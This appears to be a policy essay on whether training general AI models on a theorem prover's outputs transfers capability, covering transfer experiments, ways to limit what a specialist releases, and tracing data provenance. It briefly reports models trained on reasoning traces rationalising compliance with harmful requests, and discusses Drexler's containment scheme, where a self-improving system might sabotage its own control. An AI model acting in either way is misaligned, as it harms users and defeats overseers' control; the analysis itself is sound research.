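Training a general model on a specialist's proofs would most threaten a hold on general capability if it also improved the model's programming, science or AI research. People who debate pausing AI disagree about how strong this transfer is.

Some supporters of a selective pause think transfer is weak. They argue that AI progress is uneven because a model gets good at whatever its developers bought data and built training tasks for, and no general factor of intelligence improves its other skills. They also think only a narrow set of skills is very dangerous, mainly those that help AI systems improve AI. If they are right on both points, a developer could spend a frontier model's whole training budget on biology and get a far better biology model (one guess is 10 to 100 times better), with little risk of accidentally producing a model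 that can do AI research. Theorem provers could advance for the same reason. These supporters concede that such a pause would be hard to enforce, since companies would argue over which training tasks help AI research.

An older argument against pausing AI development is that progress in alignment and capability is almost inseparable. One premise is that the methods that make models do what people want also make them more useful, as when training on human feedback turned raw language models into assistants. Another is that researchers need capable models to test their ideas on. One of the argument's examples is a case of distillation, in which a model learned to follow instructions entirely from text written by a larger model.

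The weak-transfer argument is about data, while the inseparability argument is mostly about research methods, so they conflict less than they seem to. H3 fits the inseparability argument well, but it isn't evidence about whether training a model on a million proofs will make it better at writing software.

### Scores that rise together

If there were no general factor, models' scores in different fields should vary fairly independently. Researchers can check this with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation among models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single combination accounted for 79.4%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 92% on four tests for models from the year up to March 2024, and 64% for models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specially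 for reasoning. However, Krakauer's first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the drop is only suggestive.

A high share is weak evidence of transfer, though it seems to count against the premise of uneven progress. If each new model trains on more mathematics, code and medicine than the last, scores in all three will rise together even if no field helps another. Krakauer similarly warns that models share much of their training data and that later models tend to be better at everything. To detect transfer, researchers have to change the training data in one field and measure ability in the others.

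### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They used four tests of mathematics, four of other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exam questions) and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or spotting false statements. For each group g, they averaged the relative gains over the model's starting point:

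ΔR(g) = average over the tests in g of (score after − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index compares that average with the gain in mathematics:

TI(g) = 100 · ΔR(g) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means the other group's relative improvement was half that of mathematics. A negative index means the other group got worse while mathematics improved.

In the main comparison, all nine models trained by imitation had a negative index on the tests that need little reasoning, but eight had a positive index on other reasoning tests. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had positive indices on both groups. So the gains from imitation usually carried over to neighbouring fields, and the damage was mostly to everyday language tasks.

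Those models differed in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate reasoning traces from a larger general model, Qwen3-32B, using only traces that ended in the right answer. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

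Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated this with nearly the same problems and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows Qwen3-14B's scores from Huan and colleagues under 2025 and from Cheng and colleagues under 2026. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Test | 2025: before | 2025: imitation | 2025: RL | 2026: before | 2026: imitation | 2026: RL |
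|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% | 14.3% | 63.0% | 33.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% | 42.4% | 56.1% | 47.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% | 29.4% | 18.8% | 35.3% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% | 54.3% | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 22.0% | 59.6% |
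| HaluEval (spotting falsehoods) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 29.1% |

Both studies found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in programming and science, while imitation improved science but hurt programming and instruction following. They disagree about much else. In the repeat study, imitation did better than reinforcement learning on mathematics and science, and reinforcement learning also lowered performance in some areas.

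Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same data, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In planning, Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3. Imitation lowered Gemma's score on every test outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think this is partly because the reasoning traces came from a Qwen model and suited another Qwen model better.

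The index can mislead. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy to imitate answers without long reasoning, and its index for other reasoning was +741.5, although it got worse at programming and medical questions. The index was so high partly because the formula divides by the average gain in mathematics, which was only 18%, and partly because the copy's ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, a relative gain of 548%. Without ACPBench, this copy's index would be about −25, and the index of the copy trained by reinforcement learning would drop from 79.6 to about 15.

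The starting score on ACPBench is also suspiciously low. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same model without the training, so much of the apparent gain in planning probably came from the model learning to give its answer in the expected form. After imitation, the model scored near zero on HaluEval, apparently because it had stopped answering in the expected form.

### Why one kind of training disturbs a model more

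Huan and colleagues measured how much training had changed each model's token probabilities. On instruction-following prompts, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.283 for the copy that imitated short answers and 0.019 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. They also asked for a job resignation email, and found that reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the reply, while imitation had changed the ranking of 158. Those 158 included words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which fit a mathematics trace but not a resignation email.

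Cheng and colleagues offer a mathematical account of when such changes help. In their simplified model, a language model first picks a strategy z, such as algebra or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning on a training problem x changes the probability of each strategy on a new problem x′ like this:

new p(z | x′) ∝ old p(z | x′) · [ new p(z | x) / old p(z | x) ]^c

The exponent c measures how similar the model's internal representations of the training problem x and the new problem are. Suppose the model starts with a 0.5 probability of using algebra and a 0.5 probability of using search on both problems, and training on x moves these to 0.9 and 0.1 on x. If c is 0.5, the probability of using algebra on the new problem rises to 0.75. That helps if algebra solves the new problem and hurts if only search does. Imitation favours only the strategies the teacher demonstrated,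 so the student is more likely to lose a strategy it needs on other problems.

Transfer between fields may depend more on shared reasoning methods than on shared subject matter. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared artificial training sets that shared either a topic or a method of reasoning with the test problems. Sharing the method helped more in all 40 comparisons, across five base models. Training on a prover's output might therefore improve a model more in distant subjects that need the same kind of argument than in nearby ones that don't.

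Reinforcement learning may also bring out abilities that a model already has. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved 15.7% of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each and 90.0% with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 33.5% with one attempt but only 83.3% with 1,024, so it had become more reliable but solved fewer problems overall. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the model had rarely solved, the single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt rate rose from 34.0% to 51.0%. A test that allows one attempt per problem would show a gain in both cases.

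### Transfer is uneven and depends on order

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 items from a single field. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained between the first and last training steps. The logic problems involve people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles cover 36 other types.

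| Training field | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on almost any field improved mathematics, but little except direct training improved logic or puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had already read a lot of mathematics and needed only a little training to use it, whereas it had seen few logic problems. If so, the main concern for a hold should be fields that a general model has already partly learned.

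The science column needs caution because every copy started at around 10%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice test. The copy trained on mathematics finished at 19.6%, still below guessing. It probably improved more by learning to finish its answers properly than by learning to reason about science.

When a model was trained on two fields in turn, the order affected the results. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% in the final science test. Adding mathematics training afterwards lowered the score to 25.4%, but training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%. The differences were larger with three fields. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic, while mixing all three from the start gave 40.0% and 95.4%. The mixed training also gave 80.4% in mathematics, slightly below the 82.8% from mathematics alone.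 Adding a prover's output at the very end of training might therefore damage a general model, and mixing it with other material would probably avoid most of the damage.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on tasks with checkable answers helps with open-ended tasks, and the reverse. They also used Qwen3-4B-Base, and trained each copy on 5,000 prompts. They trained one copy on mathematics, using a rule to check its final answers, and another on ordinary conversation, using a reward model trained on human preferences to score its responses.

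| Test | Before | RL on mathematics | RL on conversation | Imitation of mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 65.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 62.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% | 10.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 5.2% |

Yin and colleagues found that training on conversation improved mathematical ability almost as much as training on mathematics did. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% with either kind of training, so the improvement was not only due to tidier formatting. But training on mathematics improved conversational ability much less than training on conversation did.

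This result weakens the worry about specialists in one way. If training on everyday conversation improves a model's mathematics and programming so much, the gain doesn't depend on anything special in mathematical data. Most of the gain on checkable tasks appeared with 1,000 prompts, which also suggests that training brought out an ability the model already had. A developer can get that gain without a theorem prover, and a rule that kept provers' outputs away from general models wouldn't prevent it.

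### A case where reinforcement helped and imitation did not

A prover's skill includes knowing when a statement is false. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built a training set for this skill by removing one assumption from true theorems. For example, every continuous function on a closed interval reaches a maximum, but the statement is false without the word "closed". One counterexample is f(x) = x on the open interval between 0 and 1, which gets ever closer to 1 without reaching it. Each of the 4,707 false statements has its own Python program to check whether a proposed counterexample works.

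Zouak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 counterexamples, then used reinforcement learning on about 3,500 other statements. The model's success rate at finding counterexamples rose from 30% to 35% after imitation, and to 46% after reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on whether the counterexample refuted the conclusion.

On GSM8K, a test of school word problems that was not used to make the training data, the model scored 83% at the start, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning. Its MATH-500 score rose from 13% to 55% and then 65%, but GSM8K is the better measure of improvement because the starting model mostly failed to follow the answer format on MATH-500.

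Imitation also made the model worse at recognising true theorems. The researchers showed it true theorems in the same format as the training problems. The untrained model recognised 27% as true and often ran out of space before giving a verdict. After imitation, it recognised none, because it had trained only on false statements and now invented a counterexample to everything. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to 66%, although it too used only false statements. When the reward included partial credit for satisfying some of the assumptions, the figure was only 33%, because a wrong counterexample then earned more than declining to give one.

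This is good evidence that a model can learn something from a verifier that it doesn't learn from the verifier's stored answers. But every test was in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also started from a model already trained by imitation, so the experiment can't show what training with the verifier alone would have achieved.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) found a different split between the gains from imitation and from reinforcement learning. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on puzzles and tested it on hard olympiad mathematics, with 32 attempts at each problem. Imitation added 7 percentage points and ordinary reinforcement learning another 6, so imitation carried over to mathematics at least as well. Their full method raised the share of problems solved from 16% to 36%.

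### When imitation does carry over

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to the idea that imitation transfers poorly. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the model showed large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. This matched the results of Huan and colleagues, who had stopped after one and a half passes. Ren, Wang and colleagues continued to eight passes. Scores in programming, science and instruction following dipped early in training, then recovered and ended above where they had started.

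Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% in science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

Ren and colleagues also varied what the model imitated, always for eight passes:

| What Qwen3-14B imitated | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
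| Mathematics solutions with reasoning traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short solutions by people, of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A number game, with reasoning traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the number game, the model combines given numbers by simple arithmetic to reach a target. The game involves almost no mathematical knowledge, but its traces are full of false starts, backtracking and checks. Imitating them raised science scores by 8.9 points, about twice the gain from imitating finished mathematics solutions. An earlier paper, *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), also found that imitation generalises much better when the data combine varied prompts with reasoning traces.

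The student's ability also matters. With the full traces, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse, and mostly learned to write at length. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) found no useful transfer between mathematics and programming in its models, but some of those models had no previous training on language. A model probably needs broad knowledge before it can apply reasoning habits learned from a teacher to a new subject.

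Training on the traces also transferred unwelcome habits, and models complied with harmful requests more often. In 67.3% of their responses to such requests, they gave a justification for helping, such as that the answer might be "for educational purposes". The figure was 31.0% after training on the same solutions without traces and 6.3% before training. Persisting through obstacles is useful in mathematics, and Ren and colleagues suspect that the model came to treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

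### What each channel is likely to carry

An archive of finished proofs most resembles the solutions without traces. Training on those solutions produced small gains of 2.8 points in programming and 4.2 in science. But the solutions were step-by-step explanations in ordinary language, so training on bare Lean proofs would probably improve performance in other subjects less. Training on a file of verdicts or best moves would help even less.

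Reasoning traces transfer much more ability to other fields, at least when a capable student trains on them for long enough. But the traces in the studies by Huan, Cheng and Ren came from Qwen3-32B, a general model. A student that gets better at programming by imitating such a model's mathematics may be learning the model's general reasoning habits, and a narrow prover's traces might not contain such habits.

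On-policy distillation makes the same problem sharper. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on mathematics prompts alone approached the teacher's level in programming and science too, when student and teacher shared a base model. When the teacher had a different base, the gains were mostly in mathematics, even if that teacher was stronger. Problems that the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved, so students were learning a way of working rather than a set of answers. One mathematics teacher was worse at science than its student, and training lowered the student's science score. The dangerous case for a hold is a "specialist" that is really a strong general model with extra training, because its general ability could transfer to the student through prompts about a single subject.

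A verifier gives the student no text to copy, so any new strategy has to come from the student's own attempts. The experiments by Yang, Yin and Zouak suggest that this improves ability in neighbouring fields and does less damage than short imitation. Labels from a formal verifier can also help train models for informal work. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes using Lean to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language, then training models to judge such proofs. These models did better on four of five tests than models trained with a well-known set of human labels. However, nobody trained a comparison model on the same proofs with labels from another language model, so the advantage may come from the proofs and not from Lean.

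A stored archive of proofs, if used only for short fine-tuning on finished proofs, is probably less effective for training than a specialist used as a live verifier. This conclusion is much less reliable as a basis for policy.

In mathematics, the distinction partly disappears. As with OpenAI's October release, a developer can use an archive's theorem statements as exercises and check the resulting proofs with Lean, or have a general model write out the missing reasoning. Either method makes a stored archive usable for the more effective kind of training without access to the specialist prover.

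The controlled experiments are also small. Most used 5,000 to 50,000 problems and models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Ren and colleagues found that transfer by imitation grew with the student's ability, so results from small models may underestimate transfer in larger ones.

Developers would probably mix a large archive of proofs into a much larger amount of other text during pretraining, which none of these experiments tested. Fine-tuning on a single subject can overwrite other skills, so imitation might work better in a mixture than these results suggest. But the proofs would be a small part of that mixture and might have little effect.

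Most of the tests are close to the training field. Programming, science questions and logic puzzles all depend on careful step-by-step work and have definite answers. We can't infer from good results on them whether training on proofs would help a model read contracts, diagnose a faulty machine or choose a promising research project.

### An experiment that could answer the question

An adequate experiment would start with several copies of one general model and give each the same amount of training:

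- One copy trains on the specialist's output.
- One trains on an equal amount of ordinary data, such as textbooks and code.
- One trains on solutions that the general model wrote itself, after a checker has removed the wrong ones.

The copy trained on ordinary data shows how much any further training helps, and the copy trained on the model's own solutions shows how much the developer could achieve without the specialist. Suppose the original model scores 50% on questions about contracts, and the three copies score 52% with ordinary data, 56% with the model's own solutions and 57% with specialist data. Keeping the specialist's output out of training would have prevented only 1 point of the 7-point gain, because the developer could have achieved the other 6 with the model's own solutions.

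The specialist has to be narrow and better than the general model in its field, or the experiment will measure distillation between two general models. A fourth copy could use the specialist only as a verifier, to compare the channels directly. Every copy should first learn the answer format of each test, so that better formatting isn't mistaken for better reasoning. The tests should include distant subjects and, since a selective pause is mainly about AI improving AI, some real tasks from AI research.

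Researchers would also need to measure scores throughout training, because scores can fall early and rise later. They would need to repeat the experiments with more than one family of models, since Qwen and Gemma responded so differently. A further version should mix the specialist's output into pretraining. That would be expensive at frontier scale, but researchers could train a series of smaller models to test whether transfer grows with size.

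A suitable specialist in mathematics is hard to find at present because the best general models outperform the provers. Chess would be a practical starting point. Stockfish is far stronger at chess than any language model and can do nothing else. If a general model trained on its games improved more at reading contracts than the other copies did, the improvement could hardly have come from information about contracts in those games.

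## Limiting what a specialist releases

The owner of a specialist can reduce what other models learn from it by releasing less. The training experiments suggest that reasoning traces carry more skill into other fields than finished proofs do, so the form of a release matters as well as its subject. From least to most instructive, the owner of a theorem prover could release:

1. a yes-or-no verdict on whether a statement is true
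2. a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a proof exists without revealing it
3. the full proof, checked in Lean
4. the proof with its reasoning trace
5. several attempts with their traces, ranked from best to worst
6. open access to the running prover

This order assumes the same number of problems each time. A million bare proofs could easily teach more than one trace.

### What a verdict can carry

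A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten thousand answers carry at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, which is about 200 words of plain text. Predictable answers carry less. If nine in ten are "yes", each answer carries 0.47 bits on average.

This count covers the answers but not the statements, so the release is small only if the statements came from somewhere other than the prover. If the prover also wrote them, a list of the true ones gives a student thousands of exercises that are known to be solvable and whose solutions Lean can check.

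The student can also learn much more from verdicts when its developer chooses the questions. The student could write eight answers to each of 1,250 problems and submit all 10,000 for judgment. The verdicts would still total 1.25 kilobytes, but they would work as rewards, each indicating whether the student should repeat what it just tried. That may be enough if the student already has most of the skill. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain on checkable tasks appeared with only 1,000 prompts.

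The owner therefore has to limit how many questions are asked and who may ask them. It could accept statements only from known alignment groups and count each group's questions across all its accounts. It could also return answers in monthly batches, which would limit a developer to twelve rounds of feedback a year.

Such limits have no effect on finished Lean proofs, because anyone can run Lean to check them. They matter for questions that only the specialist can answer, such as whether an unproved statement is true or what happens in a cell when a gene is suppressed.

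### Proving that a proof exists

Anyone who relies on a verdict alone has to trust the company that issued it. A zero-knowledge proof removes most of the need for that trust. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) defines it as a way to prove a statement that depends on secret information without revealing that information. The handbook traces the idea to the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff.

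A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, that look the same to a colour-blind person. A friend insists that they differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

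Newer systems replace the conversation with a short file, called a certificate, that anyone can check. The security company Trail of Bits gives an example in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). A program adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The certificate shows that the program ran correctly, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

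For a theorem, the program is a proof checker and the secret is the proof. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, built such a system mostly from existing tools:

1. The owner exports the theorem, its proof and every definition they depend on to one file.
2. A Lean checker processes the file inside a simulated computer.
3. The simulated computer's software turns the whole run into equations that hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before.
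4. From these equations, the software produces a certificate.
5. Anyone can check the certificate against the public theorem and a digital fingerprint of the checking program.

They tried it on three very simple theorems.

| Theorem | Lean alone: size | Lean alone: checking time | Certificate: size | Certificate: time to make | Certificate: checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not not not A" implies "not A" | 3 KB | 0.001 s | 4 KB | 15 min | 0.29 s |
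| n + 0 = 0 + n | 58 KB | 0.002 s | 4 KB | 19 min | 0.27 s |
| n + m = m + n | 61 KB | 0.003 s | 4 KB | 16 min | 0.28 s |

The certificate stays at about 4 KB regardless of the proof's length. Most of the time goes into a final step that takes equally long for every theorem. The part that depends on the proof took 12 seconds for the first theorem and 120 for the third, and Wang and colleagues expect it to dominate the total time for long proofs. They had no results for anything near research level.

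An earlier system, zkPi, used a custom design instead of a simulated computer. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) report that it could handle 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in its main mathematical library, in at most 4.5 minutes each. They wanted to protect secret software, since a proof that a program is safe may reveal parts of its source code.

Other researchers have worked on program safety without Lean. A programmer can often express the question of whether any input can make a program fail as a logical formula, and the program is safe if the formula has no solution. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues showed in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* how to prove that a simple true-or-false formula has no solution without revealing the argument. Luick, Kolesar and colleagues extended the approach in *ZKSMT* to a richer logic that also suits questions about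 programs.

All of these methods depend on the checking program being correct. When Google published a zero-knowledge proof about a quantum circuit in 2026, Trail of Bits found bugs in the checking code and used them to get a certificate for an impossibly good circuit past the check. Google fixed the bugs, and its own claim was unaffected. A similar bug in a Lean checker could let a company "prove" a false theorem.

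A student model learns hardly more from a certificate than from the verdict "true", but the certificate lets alignment researchers rely on the theorem without trusting the prover's owner.

### When knowing that an answer exists is enough

Google researchers greatly reduced the computing resources needed for a calculation that a future quantum computer would use to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues for withholding the circuits because the weakness is hard to fix. The paper instead offers a certificate, which is a zero-knowledge proof that the researchers have a circuit of a stated size. The checking program tested the circuit on about nine thousand random inputs.

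Google's improvement stayed secret for two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits with similar resource requirements in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the secrecy failed partly because his team's earlier papers already contained the key ideas. The announcement also drew attention to the problem, and people work more effectively on a problem when they know it has a solution. Gidney adds that a certificate identifies who holds the secret, which could make them a target for coercion. He now favours open publication.

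The announcement also led to a public contest to find the circuit that does this calculation with the fewest resources. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes the contest and its public benchmark for entries. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) reports circuits from the contest that need fewer resources than the limits Google had published for its lowest-gate circuit. Long, Pender and colleagues caution in the paper that the two groups counted resources and tested correctness differently. A published target and an open checker can evidently lead to a lot of progress without anyone releasing the original circuit.

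Even a rumour that a problem has been solved may be enough to start others searching for a solution. In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit quotes OpenAI's statement that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that two Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. OpenAI then spent resources estimated at more than $10 million and solved it. How much the company had heard about other people's methods is disputed.

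These cases don't show that others will soon find every hidden proof. Schrottenloher could build on published ideas, and OpenAI had a very strong model. If general models stopped improving while provers advanced, a general model might fail to find a proof even when told that one exists.

### From the full proof to open access

A full proof gives a student model something to imitate, and a trace adds the choices and mistakes that led to the proof. The specialist's owner could also publish only part of the proof, such as the main intermediate results without the steps between them.

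Naming the best of ten attempts conveys log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while ranking all ten conveys log₂(10!), or about 21.8 bits. A developer can also split the ranking into 45 pairs and train a model to prefer the better attempt in each. But if the ten items are only chess moves, a model probably learns less from the ranking than from one written trace.

Open access gives a developer the most to learn from, because the developer can collect all of these forms of output on problems it chooses. If the system also returns its token probabilities, the developer can use on-policy distillation too.

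### Drexler's compact specialists

Another approach is to build a specialist that knows little outside its field and can communicate only in that field's notation. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) proposed a way to extract such specialists from a more capable system. MDL stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of a system. Drexler uses "distillation" to mean compression, not training a student on a teacher's outputs.

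Drexler starts from four assumptions. AI systems can already improve themselves rapidly, nobody can see what they know, people will use them anyway, and nobody has fully solved the problem of controlling superintelligent agents. He also assumes that self-improvement comes before the systems become dangerous agents, or that developers can return to an earlier, harmless version and start again from there. Otherwise the system might sabotage the process, which has five parts:

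1. Developers have the system produce the smallest version of itself that can still learn any subject. Vocabulary, history and other facts take up space and are easy to teach later, so compression tends to remove them, along with any plans that depend on them.
2. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner general study skills and then one carefully audited subject each, such as theorem proving.
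3. They can compress each specialist again to remove what its subject doesn't need, including the ability to learn.
4. They connect it to users only through the notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications.
5. They reset it to a saved state after each task, so that it can't build up knowledge from the tasks.

The restricted notation would limit what a prover releases, since a prover that produces only formal expressions can't write out its reasoning in English. But Drexler designed the scheme to keep knowledge of the world out of the specialist, whereas a hold has to keep the specialist's skill out of general models. He even suggests a looser version that saves theorems and designs for later use, and such a collection would make good training data.

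Drexler acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system might infer about other subjects from what it has been taught, and that people could combine safe specialists into a dangerous system. The compact learner is another weak point, since anyone who stole it could teach it any subject.

The proposal also fits current technology poorly, because most specialists today start as general models and so already have the broad knowledge that Drexler wanted to remove.

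### What mathematicians want companies to release

Mathematicians have mostly asked AI companies to reveal more. After the Navier–Stokes result, Woit argued that anyone who uses AI agents to prove something should explain in detail how they did it, as experimental scientists do, so that others can adopt the method. One reader replied that nobody asks this of human mathematicians and that a machine-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics.

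Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the real product of mathematics is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are by-products. On that view, a zero-knowledge proof withholds the understanding, which is the most valuable part.

The most detailed requests come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), the group at the Institute for Advanced Study that asked companies to publish their prompts. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It formed after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that members are unpaid and can speak freely in public.

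AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to publish it in the usual way. For results that nobody understands yet, it asks the company to:

- search the literature and credit earlier ideas
- write each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper
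- put it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost
- formalise the proof where possible
- explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the results

OpenAI drew on this advice for its October release and promised to fund workshops and conferences, but it published reasoning summaries for only ten results.

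The requested model name, cost, citations and number of failures would hardly help anyone train a model. But readable proofs and reasoning summaries are close to the material that helped student models most in the training experiments. AGMAI also encourages companies to release the model's unedited first drafts and to provide machine-readable links between each formal proof and its written version. The linked proofs would be ready-made examples for teaching a model to translate between written mathematics and Lean.

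Like the mathematicians, alignment researchers need more than a certificate. For instance, a certificate would show that two programs will always cooperate, but not how to design the next pair. Under a hold, fully meeting that need would make the leak worse.

### The least revealing form that still works

How much an owner has to release depends on what the recipient wants to do.

| Output | Purpose | Least revealing form that would work |
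|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Relying on the result | Zero-knowledge proof |
| Theorem | Using the method elsewhere | Readable proof, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning |
| Verified program | Running it | Compiled program and a zero-knowledge proof that it meets its specification |
| Verified program | Changing it | Source code and its proof |
| Interpretability finding | Deciding whether to deploy a model | Verdict or score |
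| Interpretability finding | Repairing the model | Written explanation |

For theorems, the conflict is reduced because researchers need far fewer proofs than developers do. An alignment group might need to understand ten proofs thoroughly, but a developer would gain very little from training a model on ten. The owner could issue certificates for most results and write full explanations only for the few that researchers request. Any cap on explanations would have to be low, since Ren and colleagues got large gains from 2,500 examples by repeating them eight times.

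Verified programs are harder to protect because users need the program itself, and skilled people or AI tools can partly reconstruct source code from a compiled version. The owner can still withhold the proof, including its invariants. But security reviewers often want to read the source code, and they would have good reason to insist on it for software meant to confine a dangerous AI system.

Interpretability findings gain least from zero-knowledge methods because no formal checker can confirm that an explanation is true. A certificate could show that a particular tool produced a particular score on a secret model, but not that the score means what the tool's makers think it means. Generating the certificate for a large neural network would also take far more computation than checking a simple theorem. A regulator could work with the score if independent researchers had tested the tool on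 other models, but an engineer trying to find out why a model answers English prompts in Russian needs to read the explanation.

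## Keeping specialist outputs out of general training

The developer of a general model can still leave a specialist's outputs out of the training data after they become public, but must first recognise them. This gets harder with each step between the specialist and the training set.

### How a proof loses its origin

Suppose a hold forbids training general models on the outputs of a certain prover. One of its proofs could still reach a training set like this:

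1. The prover writes the proof. Its owner's log records the prover's version, the date and the problem.
2. The owner uploads the proof to a public repository, where a note on the front page explains that a prover wrote the files. A volunteer tidies the proof and adds it to a shared library. The library's history names the volunteer as the contributor.
3. A web crawler copies the library. It saves the text, the web address and the date, but the note stays behind in the original repository.
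4. An AI company has a general model rewrite the proof as a textbook explanation. The company's records name the general model as the writer.
5. The company removes duplicates and mixes the explanation with billions of other documents for pretraining.

The origin is first lost at step 2. Until step 4, someone could recover it by comparing the library with the owner's log. After that, the comparison may fail because the explanation shares few words with the proof. Nobody in this chain has hidden anything, and rewriting documents is an ordinary technique. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used prompts that turn scientific papers into lectures and exams.

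### Labels that travel with the data

One remedy is to attach a label to the proof at step 1 and make every later product inherit it. The theory comes from computer security, where Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave every file and variable a security class. An operator, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several objects, and an arrow shows where information may go. A value computed from a₁ to aₙ may enter b only if:

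class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

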